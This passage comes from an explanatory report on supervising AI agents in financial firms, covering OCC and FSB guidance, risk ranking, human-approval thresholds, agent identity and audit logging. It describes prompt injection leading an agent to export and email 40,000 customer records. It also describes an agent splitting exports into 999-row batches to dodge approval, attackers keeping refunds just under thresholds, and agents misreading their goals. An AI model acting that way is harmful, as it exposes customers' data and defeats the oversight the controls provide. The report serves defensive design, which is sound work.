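The OCC expects a human reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to refuse or stop an action. Capacity is probably the hardest of these to provide. An employee who has to review 600 refunds in a working day has less than a minute for each, and may end up approving all of them.

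The framework also covers false statements to customers, which tool-call monitoring can easily miss. An agent that misstates a fee, an interest rate or the status of an account can harm the customer and make the bank liable. The audit log would show an email sent to the right customer at the right address, so the bank has to check the text of the email against its own records to find the error. The OCC suggests limiting what an agent can state automatically and requiring verification where a wrong answer would do more damage.

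### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB published its draft practices on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. It wrote them for all types of financial firm in all its members' countries, so they are broader than the OCC's framework. In the draft, the FSB calls them a menu and says they are not an international standard. It expects more from large, complex firms and from firms that use AI in critical work. Small firms can adapt the practices or apply only those relevant to them.

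Four practices concern the whole firm. Directors and senior managers align the use of AI with the firm's strategy, and the firm assigns responsibilities, includes AI in its ordinary risk management and adapts as the technology changes. Six more concern each use of AI: assessing its importance and risk, selecting a system, managing data, explaining results, checking performance and providing human oversight. The last two cover cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The final report also has 12 practices, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report.

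Orrick (2026), another law firm, notes that the FSB did not design the draft practices for the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although some of the practices would help with those risks. The draft predates the July incident in which experimental OpenAI models broke into outside systems.

The draft's most useful passage for detecting a bulk export is in the practice on human oversight. The FSB suggests that firms monitor the steps an agent takes, especially "tool access patterns" that may indicate misuse or scope creep, in which an agent gradually does more than its task requires. Its examples are an agent that queries databases it doesn't need and one that accesses customer records more broadly than it needs to.

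The second example closely fits the slow export, because the bank can see that pattern only by comparing the agent's searches with the messages it had to answer.

The draft also suggests that a firm might record the agent's reasoning at each point where it made its own decision, the tools and data it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. Recording that interpretation can expose a misunderstanding. For example, if the agent marks a complaint as resolved because it sent a reply, while the customer is still waiting for her refund, the bank can see that it needs to correct the agent's goal.

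These passages come from the June draft, so a firm that wants to rely on them should check the October text. The FSB also gives no figure for how many extra records are too many, which leaves the hardest practical question open.

The FSB's draft also suggests monitoring the human reviewers, by investigating cases where staff approve everything an agent proposes or override it so often that the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal. This would help interpret the figures from Lloyds Banking Group, where staff changed the agents' recommendations less often over time. The bank could have experts recheck a sample of approved cases to see whether the recommendations had improved.

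The FSB acknowledges in the draft that how to assess an agent's performance is still an active area of research. A firm has to judge whether the agent reached its goal and whether the steps it took were appropriate. The customer-service agent that opens 200 unnecessary records before issuing a correct refund would reach its goal but take inappropriate steps.

### What changed in the final report

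CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after comments on the draft. The FSB also cited firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks and controls involved. The final version calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and recommends clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval.

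This changes the emphasis more than the direction. The draft had already linked the level of oversight to an agent's risk and autonomy, and suggested that firms define which actions need a person's approval. A firm that followed the draft carefully would probably have little to redo.

The FSB reversed one draft recommendation, which suggested that firms with a growing number of agents adapt their human-resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In the final report, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

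The new wording suggests why the comparison with employees was dropped. Controls on staff rely on assumptions about people. A bank checks a new clerk's background, trains her, and gives her more freedom as she builds a good record. She understands without being told that "clear the complaints queue" doesn't mean closing complaints unread, and she knows she could lose her job for stealing data. An agent may take the instruction literally and has no job to lose. It can also behave differently after an update, so its good record may be a poor guide to what it will do next.

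The comparison with employees is still partly useful, because an agent also needs its own identity, a defined role and somebody responsible for its work. These controls are worth keeping because they limit and record access whether or not the agent resembles a person. The comparison becomes dangerous when it leads managers to trust an agent as they would an experienced colleague.

### Brokers and supervisors outside the United States

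The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or disclose sensitive data. It adds that agents take many steps, which can make a result hard to trace.

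In a report, FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, how to track its actions, where to require human review, and how to restrict its behaviour. The report creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules still bind brokers, including the rule that each firm must have a system for supervising its business. A broker that lets an agent contact customers must include the agent in that system.

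In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. That May, it and the Bank of England set up an AI Consortium to gather outside views on how financial firms use AI. A separate public-private group keeps a library of emergency scenarios for British firms to rehearse. The FSB's draft describes one added in 2026, in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and steal data. Firms may therefore have to detect other people's agents as well as their own.

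The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone further towards AI-specific guidance. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and cover agents. It had also brought together banks, technology companies and consultants in a project called MindForge, which in March 2026 produced a toolkit for managing AI risk.

Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has published non-binding guidance on the technology risks of AI, which explains how firms can apply DORA to AI systems. A German bank that ignores the guidance must still meet DORA's binding and fairly specific requirements on access, monitoring and alerts, which is an important difference from the American position.

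### Where the documents agree and differ

The OCC and the FSB agree on the main principle that controls should depend on what an agent can do and how much harm could follow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In its draft, the FSB similarly warns that an agent with a minor task can be high-risk if it has access to a lot of sensitive data. Both views imply that the invented bank should worry more about the export tool than about how advanced its model is.

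The FSB "strongly encouraged" directors and senior managers to refer to its practices, whereas the OCC wrote for examiners and does not expect banks to grade themselves against its framework. The FSB's draft is more specific about monitoring because it names patterns to look for and items to record. According to the law firms, the OCC's framework is stronger on containing an agent that has already gone wrong.

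Under the OCC's definition, a person who monitors an agent must be able to intervene in practice. The FSB, however, doubts that people can watch large numbers of agents in real time. They can both be right if software monitors the agents and alerts a person to the few cases that matter. The FSB's draft allows this but keeps the firm and its staff accountable. The arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the alerts, because a person can't intervene in a case that the software doesn't flag.

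### Industry objections and the charge of vagueness

Before any of this guidance appeared, the American Bankers Association said in an October 2025 letter that federal AI laws must not create duplicate or inconsistent requirements for banks (ABA Banking Journal). It favoured voluntary standards and certification for the AI supply chain. The association was also one of many bodies that commented on the FSB's draft, along with banking associations from Germany and Spain (FSB, 2026).

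Guidance can add to a bank's burden even when it is voluntary. One case study in the FSB's draft describes banks that certify each agent for use within defined limits before deploying it. Certification may be worthwhile for a bank with hundreds of reusable agents but a waste of effort for a bank with two. If an examiner asked the bank with two agents why it had no certification scheme, the bank might build one just to avoid an argument.

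Critics on the other side find the guidance too vague. The opinion article in American Banker argues that the April model-risk guidance left bankers to work out many concerns about agents for themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the count must have started very low and the growth is less alarming than it looks, but the complaint about the guidance doesn't depend on that figure.

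The November framework only partly addresses this criticism. It gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask about, but not of what would satisfy them. For example, its 16 components don't specify whether a bank's agent should trigger an alert after 50 unexplained customer searches or 5,000.

Supervisors could ask each firm to set its own limit on how many records an agent opens in a day, explain how it chose the limit and show that the alert works. DORA already takes roughly this approach by requiring alert thresholds without specifying them. Asking firms to do this would give examiners something definite to check while leaving the choice of control to the bank. A single limit for every bank would be a mistake, because a fraud-detection agent may need to open thousands of records in a day and a mortgage agent only a few dozen.

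## Ranking actions by risk and deciding which need human approval

To set limits for an agent, a bank first lists every action the agent can take. It then ranks the actions by the harm they could do and decides which the agent may take without a person's approval. Reviewing the rest takes staff time, so the bank also has to check that it has enough reviewers.

### Listing every action

The OCC suggests an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). To rank actions, a bank needs a more detailed list, with an entry for every action each tool can take.

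A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do. A tool called "update customer" might correct a misspelt name or replace the account that receives a customer's savings withdrawals, and those actions need separate entries in the bank's list. A tool that runs any database query has no fixed set of actions, so the bank has to look at the permissions of the account behind the tool and assume that the agent can do everything they allow. If a tool passes work to another agent, the list also has to include whatever that agent can do.

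The OCC also suggests stating an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested". If an agent "may refund a card fee to the account that paid it, within 90 days of the charge", a tester can request a refund of last year's fee and see whether it goes through. "Handles card-fee complaints" is too vague to test. Mayer Brown's example is a customer-service agent with less freedom than the invented bank's. It may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims.

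Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat an action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, an agent might waive an overdraft charge that any clerk would have waived, although the bank never gave it authority over overdrafts. The waiver would show that the bank's limits on the agent don't work.

### Ranking each action

For each entry on the list, the bank considers six things:

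- how much harm a wrong action could do
- whether the bank can undo it
- how sensitive the data is
- how many customers it affects
- where the money or data goes
- how much the agent does before a person sees it

These overlap with the seven factors in the OCC's method, which Steptoe lists as decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Explainability and provenance (where the system came from) describe the agent more than the action, so the bank can assess them once for each agent. The OCC doesn't list destination separately, but a bank needs to know it to judge an export, because a 40,000-row report that is routine in the mortgage department's own folder would be a serious breach if it were emailed to a stranger.

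The table applies these questions to seven actions that can do serious damage in a financial firm. The last column is a starting point that a firm would adjust to the agent's job.

| Action | Main danger | Can the firm undo it? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | It exposes thousands of customers at once | No, once the data has left the firm | Forbid, or require two people to approve it |
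| Payment | Money goes to the wrong person | Sometimes, if the recipient hasn't moved it | Cap the amount and require approval for new recipients |
| Changed payee details | Later payments go to a fraudster | Yes, until the next payment | Require approval after a call to a number already on file |
| Released fraud hold | A suspicious payment goes ahead | Rarely | Require a fraud analyst's approval |
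| Trade | The firm or its client takes a market loss | Only by trading back at the new price | Cap each trade and the daily total |
| Credential reset | A stranger takes over an account | Yes, but not what the stranger did meanwhile | Require approval, and forbid for administrator accounts |
| Deleted records | The firm loses customer data or evidence | Only from a backup | Forbid permanent deletion |

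The risk of changing payee details is easy to underrate because the action moves no money and edits one field for one customer. But if the bank pays a £60,000 invoice to the new account a week later, the payment will look correct because it matches the bank's own records.

Adding up scores can hide this sort of danger. Suppose the bank scores each of the six considerations from 1 to 3. A payee change might score 3 for harm, 2 for reversibility, 2 for sensitivity, 1 for customers, 3 for destination and 2 for autonomy, for a total of 13. A newsletter to 40,000 customers might score 1, 3, 1, 3, 3 and 2 in the same order, which is also 13, although the worst likely result is that it annoys some customers. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula. A safer rule is to let the worst plausible harm set a minimum level of control and use the other considerations only to raise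 it.

### The OCC's four tiers

The OCC's framework includes four illustrative risk tiers for uses of AI. The table condenses the version in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy, high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
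| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; agent-initiated messages to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance that changes internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible, with limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
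| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data; people keep full control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; answers to employees' general questions |

The OCC's comparison of a simple payment agent with an advanced drafting tool shows how the tiers work. For example, a payment program might pay any invoice whose number matches a purchase order. Although it follows one fixed rule, anyone who can forge a purchase order can make it send money. A drafting tool might use the most capable model available and still get a paragraph wrong, but if it can only write internal drafts, a colleague has a chance to spot the error before anyone acts on it. The payment program is therefore riskier, even though it is simpler.

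The same product can also fall into different tiers depending on how it is used. General code assistance is in Tier 4, but it moves to Tier 2 when it changes internal code or access to data. Steptoe points out that new permissions can materially change an agent's risk even if its underlying model stays the same.

Crowell & Moring explain that departing from the framework is not by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct something. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk.

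A tier applies to a whole use of AI, so it is too broad for deciding which tool calls need approval. The customer-service agent writes to customers, like a Tier 2 system, but it also issues refunds, like a Tier 1 payment agent. If the bank treated every call the same, it would either delay harmless searches or let exports through without approval. The tier is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test and review the agent as a whole.

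The tiers are also circular, because Tier 3 assumes that a person must approve the output, so a bank can lower a system's tier by adding a reviewer. If that reviewer approves everything unread, the system is as dangerous as before but has weaker controls. Crowell & Moring advise banks that rely on human review to make sure it doesn't shrink to "a nominal click". A bank can avoid this problem by ranking each action as if nobody will check it, then recording separately how much the review reduces the risk.

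### Ranking tools in combination

The combination of customer search and email deserves a higher risk rank than either tool alone, because an agent with both can email any record it can open to someone outside the bank. A customer search does little harm while its results stay inside the bank, and an email tool with no access to customer data can leak little.

The danger increases when the agent also reads messages from strangers, because any of those messages could contain a prompt injection. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The hypothetical bank's agent has all three, even without its export tool.

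Checking every pair of tools by hand soon becomes impractical, since four tools make six pairs but 30 make 435. It is quicker to label each tool by whether it reads sensitive data, takes in outside text, sends data out, moves money or changes a record that another tool relies on. The bank can then concentrate on agents whose tools have a dangerous mix of labels.

The bank should let the customer-service agent email only the customer whose message it is answering, and search only for that customer's records. If the agent also carries over no data from earlier conversations, an injected instruction can't make it send one customer's records to another. Allowing email to any customer's address on file would be too loose, because a thief can open an account and then has an address on file.

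An agent that can both search for customers and issue refunds can also cause large losses through small payments. If it finds 4,800 customers in a day and refunds each of them £10, it gives away £48,000. A limit on each refund doesn't prevent this, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

A dangerous pair of actions can also be split between two agents. For example, one agent might update customers' email addresses while another sends statements to the address on file. Each may look safe to the team that owns it, but an attacker who tricks the first into changing an address will receive the customer's statements from the second. The bank can find such pairs only if all its agents are in one inventory.

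### Choosing a treatment for each tool

A bank can allow and log an action, cap it, require approval for it or forbid it. The table ranks the running example's four tools from most to least dangerous, taking the pairs into account. Autonomy is the same for all four, because without added controls the agent would make every call alone.

| Tool | Consequence and reversibility | Data and customers | Destination | Treatment |
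|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export a report | Severe, and irreversible if the report leaves the bank | Sensitive data on up to 40,000 customers | A file that other tools can send anywhere | Forbid. Staff who need a report request it separately |
| Send email | Potentially severe and irreversible | Anything the agent has read | Outside the bank | Allow and log replies to the customer who wrote in. Forbid all other addresses |
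| Issue a refund | Small for one refund but large for thousands; hard to recover | Little data, one customer at a time | The account that paid the fee | Require approval above a set amount, and cap the daily total |
| Search customers | Low alone but high with email | Sensitive data, one customer at a time | The agent's working context and the model's host | Cap at the one customer who wrote in, and log |

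Forbidding the export tool is reasonable because a customer-service agent doesn't need it. Human approval makes sense for actions that are sometimes necessary and sometimes dangerous. If the agent's job never requires an action, asking a person to approve it adds work and the risk of a mistake for no benefit.

The bank has to revisit the table whenever the agent gets a new tool, wider permissions or a different job. The OCC suggests, for instance, that a system approved for internal research may need another review before it deals with customers (Mayer Brown). A new tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous when combined with one the agent already has.

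### Approval, monitoring and dual authorisation

The FSB recommends clear approval triggers. These work best when they are facts that software can check, such as an amount, a new recipient or a number of customers. "Ask when unsure" is a poor trigger because a model that has misunderstood its task, or is following an injected instruction, may show no sign of doubt. The policy gateway, which is software outside the model, should therefore apply the triggers.

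Human monitoring suits harm that builds up slowly or is easy to reverse. In the ten-day export, for example, a person who receives an alert on the first morning can stop most of it. Monitoring is much weaker against a single large payment or an email with 40,000 records attached, since the damage is complete before anyone can react. Such actions need to be approved beforehand or banned. The FSB warned in its draft that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports.

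Banks have long required two people to approve large payments, a control called dual authorisation. It also suits exports, major payee changes and resets of powerful accounts. An agent shouldn't count as one of the two approvers. If a clerk tells an agent to prepare an export and then approves it herself, the record shows a request and an approval, but one person has controlled both. The approvers should be two people who did not give the agent its instructions, and each should decide before seeing the other's answer.

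A reviewer needs to see the exact tool call, including the amount or number of records and the full destination. The screen should also show the customer's original message, the relevant facts from the bank's records, the agent's earlier calls on the same task and the reason the request needs approval. For a £120 refund, the screen should include the disputed charges, the account that will receive the money and any other refunds to that customer this month.

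The agent's explanation can help the reviewer, but the screen should show it separately from the evidence. An agent following an injected instruction might describe an export as "monthly report for the mortgage team". A reviewer who sees only that description can't tell that the export is going outside the bank.

Greenberg Traurig notes that a reviewer may need to modify or pause an action as well as reject it. If nobody answers in time, the request should expire and the action should not run. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmful action through by requesting it when the reviewers are busy.

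### How well people review

Much of the recent evidence on approving agents' actions comes from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different, so approval fatigue sets in.

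Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. That is often reasonable in programming, where an engineer can restore an earlier version of the code, but a bank can't make a customer list confidential again after an agent emails it out. The study uses Anthropic's data on its own product and doesn't measure how many harmful actions people caught.

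*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) measured how often radiologists missed a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement is called automation bias. Checking a refund is easier than reading a mammogram, so the effect may well be smaller in a bank. Still, the result is a good reason to show reviewers the evidence before the agent's recommendation.

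Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Approving tool calls is a different task, but harmful requests are likely to be rare there too. A bank can mix invented harmful requests into the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

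None of these studies tested bank staff who approve an agent's payments, so a bank needs its own figures. Still, together they make it hard to defend a plan that assumes reviewers catch everything.

### How many reviewers a threshold needs

To estimate how many reviewers it needs, a bank can multiply the number of requests a day by the minutes each one takes, then divide by the minutes in a reviewer's workday. At three minutes a request, one person can review 160 requests in eight hours. If the threshold for human approval produces 640 requests a day, the bank needs four reviewers.

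Four reviewers is the minimum, because it assumes no breaks and an even flow of work. With six hours of reviewing a day, each person handles 120 requests and the bank needs six people. If half of the 640 requests arrive within two hours, the bank needs eight reviewers during those hours, or customers have to wait. Dual authorisation doubles these staffing figures.

Suppose the invented bank expands its customer-service agent until it issues 4,000 refunds a day, worth £140,000 in total. Most are small and a few are large. The next table shows how the approval threshold affects reviewers' workload, assuming each request takes three minutes to review and each reviewer works a full eight-hour day. The refund figures are invented.

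| Approval needed above | Requests a day | Reviewers | Refunds paid without approval each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | 1,280 | 8 | £27,200 |
| £50 | 640 | 4 | £49,600 |
| £100 | 320 | 2 | £72,000 |
| £250 | 80 | 1, half the day | £108,000 |

Raising the threshold from £50 to £100 frees two reviewers and lets another £22,400 a day in refunds go out unchecked. Most of that money is owed to the customers who receive it, so the bank has to estimate how much would be refunded wrongly. If a reviewer costs £200 a day, the two reviewers cover their cost only if they stop at least £400 of wrong refunds a day, or 1.8% of the £22,400. If they catch only 70% of wrong refunds, about 2.6% of the £22,400 has to be wrong for them to cover their cost.

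Lowering the threshold from £50 to £25 would also bring £22,400 a day under review, but it would require four more reviewers because the refunds are smaller. The error rate would have to be about 3.6% to justify them, even if they caught every mistake. On these figures, the bank should probably keep the threshold at £50 or raise it, unless it has evidence that small refunds often go wrong.

This calculation assumes ordinary mistakes. An attacker who learns that the threshold is £50 can request thousands of refunds of £49, and none would reach a reviewer. A cap on the daily total limits that loss. If refunds paid without human approval normally come to £49,600 a day and the bank holds all refunds for review after £60,000, an attacker can take about £10,400 on a normal day before a person has to review any requests. But the bank will also reach the cap after a real system failure, when thousands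 of customers are owed refunds, so it needs extra reviewers it can call on.

The bank can often reduce reviewers' workload without taking more risk by choosing a better trigger for human approval. For example, ordinary software can check whether the records show two identical charges on the same day. The bank could automatically refund these duplicate charges up to £100 and require approval for refunds above £25 when the records don't support the complaint. Reviewers would then spend their time on the cases that need judgement.

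Cutting the time for each review is a worse way to save money. At one minute a request, two people could handle all 640, but they would have little time to read the customer's message and check the charges. The bank should time real reviews before it chooses a threshold, and keep timing them afterwards. If the average falls from three minutes to 20 seconds while the requests stay similar, the reviewers have probably stopped reading them.

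A bulk export doesn't fit this kind of calculation. A bank can absorb a few wrong refunds, but one wrongly approved export could expose 40,000 customers. A threshold based on rows is also easy to avoid, because an agent that needs approval for more than 1,000 rows can export 999 at a time. If another agent needs to export data, the bank should count the customers across all of that agent's exports and require two people to approve any export that would take the total over the limit.

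## Identifying each agent and recording what it did

A bank can enforce a daily cap on an agent's refunds only if it can tell which refunds that agent issued. That isn't possible when the agent issues them under somebody else's name.

### Why a borrowed login defeats monitoring

The quickest way to give an agent access to a bank's systems is to let it sign in as an employee. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo say this is common and warn that it leaves gaps in accountability.

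Suppose a clerk who opens about 60 customer records a day lets an agent use her login, and the agent opens another 200 an hour. The log records all of this activity under her name. The bank can't tell which records the agent opened, so it can't compare them with the messages the agent had to answer. If the total sets off an alert, investigators will probably start by questioning the clerk. The bank also can't cut off the agent without locking her out.

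An agent that uses an employee's login also gets all her permissions. If she can approve exports, the agent can approve one she has never seen.

Banks also need non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so that the person can't credibly deny it later. If a clerk denies sending a payment and an agent had her login, the bank can't prove from the login alone which of them sent it.

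A separate login shows which agent acted, but it doesn't protect a firm that has given the agent far too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario about a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made the calls.

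### An identity for each agent

The bank starts by registering the agent under a unique identifier, with its owner, purpose, tools and current version. It can record these details in the inventory of systems that New York's regulation and DORA already require. The agencies advise firms to refuse access to any agent that isn't on a trusted register, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io.

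The agent then needs a way to prove its identity. A fixed access key is poor proof, because anyone who copies the key can use it. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and certificates. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, is one existing way to do this. A SPIFFE system checks facts about a program, such as which machine it is running on, and then issues it a certificate that soon expires, so nobody has to store a password in a file where an intruder could find it.

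NIST is still working out how such standards should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft that consists mostly of questions, proposes a project to demonstrate them. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), offers a summary of those comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the OCC also uses for AI.) Banks can already use the underlying standards, but they don't yet have a finished NIST guide.

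### The person the agent acts for

An agent's identity doesn't show whose authority it is using. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that some agents act on behalf of an individual, while others have an independent identity or work as privileged parts of a system. A bank needs to decide which arrangement applies to each agent, because it affects the agent's permissions and who answers for its actions.

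When an employee gives an agent a task, the agent's credential should name both of them. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access without sharing a password, has an extension that does this. The credential lists the employee as the person with authority and the agent as the one acting on that authority, and the bank's systems can allow only actions that both are permitted to take. Under that rule, the branch clerk who asked for a customer list would have received only her own branch's customers.

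The hypothetical customer-service agent is a harder case because its tasks start with a customer's message, and the customer has authority only over her own account. The bank should therefore record her message as the trigger and the manager who deployed the agent as the person responsible for it.

### Access for one task at a time

Under least privilege, the agent should have access to one customer's record while it deals with her message, and lose that access afterwards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools, includes rules that can help with this. In MCP, each tool sits behind a program called a server, which receives the agent's calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth access tokens, which are temporary credentials that the agent's software sends with every request. For a customer search, the process works like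 this:

1. The agent's software calls the search server without a token. The server refuses and names the permission, or "scope", that the call needs.
2. The software asks a separate authorization server for a token with that scope, and specifies that it will use the token at the search server.
3. The authorization server asks a person to agree if necessary, and issues the token.
4. The software repeats the call with the token. The search server checks that the token is valid and intended for that server, then runs the search.

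If the agent later tries an action its token doesn't cover, the server can specify the missing scope and the software can request a new token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens meant for other servers and not to pass an agent's token on to another system, so a thief who steals a token from a search server can't use it to issue refunds. It also recommends short-lived tokens, because a thief's requests look legitimate for as long as the token works.

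These rules leave gaps that a bank has to close itself. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a tool that supports the protocol may not check tokens. When an agent needs more access, its software normally requests the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so the agent's access grows during a long session. The bank can prevent that by starting each task with a new token.

The third gap is that scopes are often too broad. A scope called "read customers" could give access to one customer's record or to two million. Fisher and Galluzzo point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows much more specific permissions. With it, the bank could issue a token that gives access to one customer's record for ten minutes after her message arrives. An agent that tried to collect 48,000 records through small searches would need 48,000 tokens, and the authorization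 server would refuse any request without a matching message.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent with a less predictable job, and Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions. A bank can start such an agent with very little access and have a person decide on each request for more customer data. The Australian-led guidance is more cautious and recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customers' bank records hardly fits that description, so a bank that deploys one goes beyond this advice.

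### Separate identities for sub-agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the sub-agent uses the first agent's identity, the bank can't tell which of them made a call.

Each sub-agent needs its own identity and narrower permissions than the agent that gives it work. If a customer-service agent asks a sub-agent to check whether a card fee was charged twice, the sub-agent needs to read that customer's recent card transactions, but it doesn't need to send email or issue refunds. It should get a new token that only lets it read those transactions, and the log should record which agent requested the work.

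That link matters most when work passes through several agents. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping "delegated-lineage records", which let a firm reconstruct who authorised an important action and how that authority changed as one agent handed work to another. Without them, the bank might know that a sub-agent sent 40,000 records to a stranger but not which message led to it.

### What a log entry contains

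The entry below records the 40,000-row export in the bank's original set-up, before the bank removed the agent's export tool. All the details are fictional.

| Field | Entry | What it tells the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 7,204,118; 9 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | The order of events, and whether any entries are missing |
| Agent | cs-agent-04, version 2.3; no parent agent | Which agent made the call, and whether another agent asked it to |
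| Model version | supplier-model-2026-09-15 | Whether the call followed a model update |
| User | Head of card services, under standing permission SP-31 | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Task and trigger | Task K-3310, from customer message M-88213 | What started the work |
| Purpose | Card-fee complaint | Whether the call fits the task |
| Credential | Token T-5519, expires 14:45; search, export, email, refund | What else the agent could have done |
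| Tool | Export a report | What kind of action it took |
| Parameters | Mortgages due for renewal, January to March 2027; name, address, email, balance | What data it requested |
| Rows returned | 40,000 | How many customers it affected |
| Destination | Internal file store, customer-service folder | Where the data went |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, "exports to internal storage" | Why the gateway let it through |
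| Approver | None required | Whether a person checked it |
| Outcome | Succeeded at 14:32:19; created file F-9027 | Whether it worked, and what to look for next |

The purpose and the parameters don't match, because a complaint about a card fee gives the agent no reason to export mortgage data. The file was still inside the bank at that point, so the leak would appear only in the entry for the next call, with the same task number, file F-9027 as an attachment and an outside email address as the destination.

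The entry also helps the bank work out the cause. Hidden instructions in message M-88213 would suggest prompt injection, while a missing or invented message number would suggest a stolen key. Whatever the cause, the credential shows that the agent had more access than it needed to handle a card-fee complaint.

None of this works if the agent fills in its own log. The policy gateway should record the call and its decision, and the database should count the rows. The bank's software should set the purpose when the message arrives, before the model reads it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. Separate fields for the trigger and the tool call make that possible.

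The gateway should also log calls that it blocks. An agent that makes 30 blocked attempts to export a report has done no damage yet, but its owner needs to know about them.

### OpenTelemetry's format for agent activity

A bank with agents from several suppliers will want them all to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, provides a shared format. The format records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and links the spans from one task into a "trace". The trace of a £10 refund would include a span for the agent's run, one for each request to the model and one for each tool call.

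OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. A difference between the two model fields can reveal a change on the supplier's side. The monitoring company Honeycomb advises developers to give each sub-agent its own name and to record each handover as a span of the agent that made the request.

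These traces are useful for an audit log but can't replace it. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* fairly criticises the fields for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it. The bank has to add fields for the user, purpose, policy decision and approver. Engineers also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but an audit log that kept only one call in ten would probably miss the export. OpenTelemetry still labelled the agent fields "in development" before moving them to a separate repository, so their names may change.

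### Protecting the log

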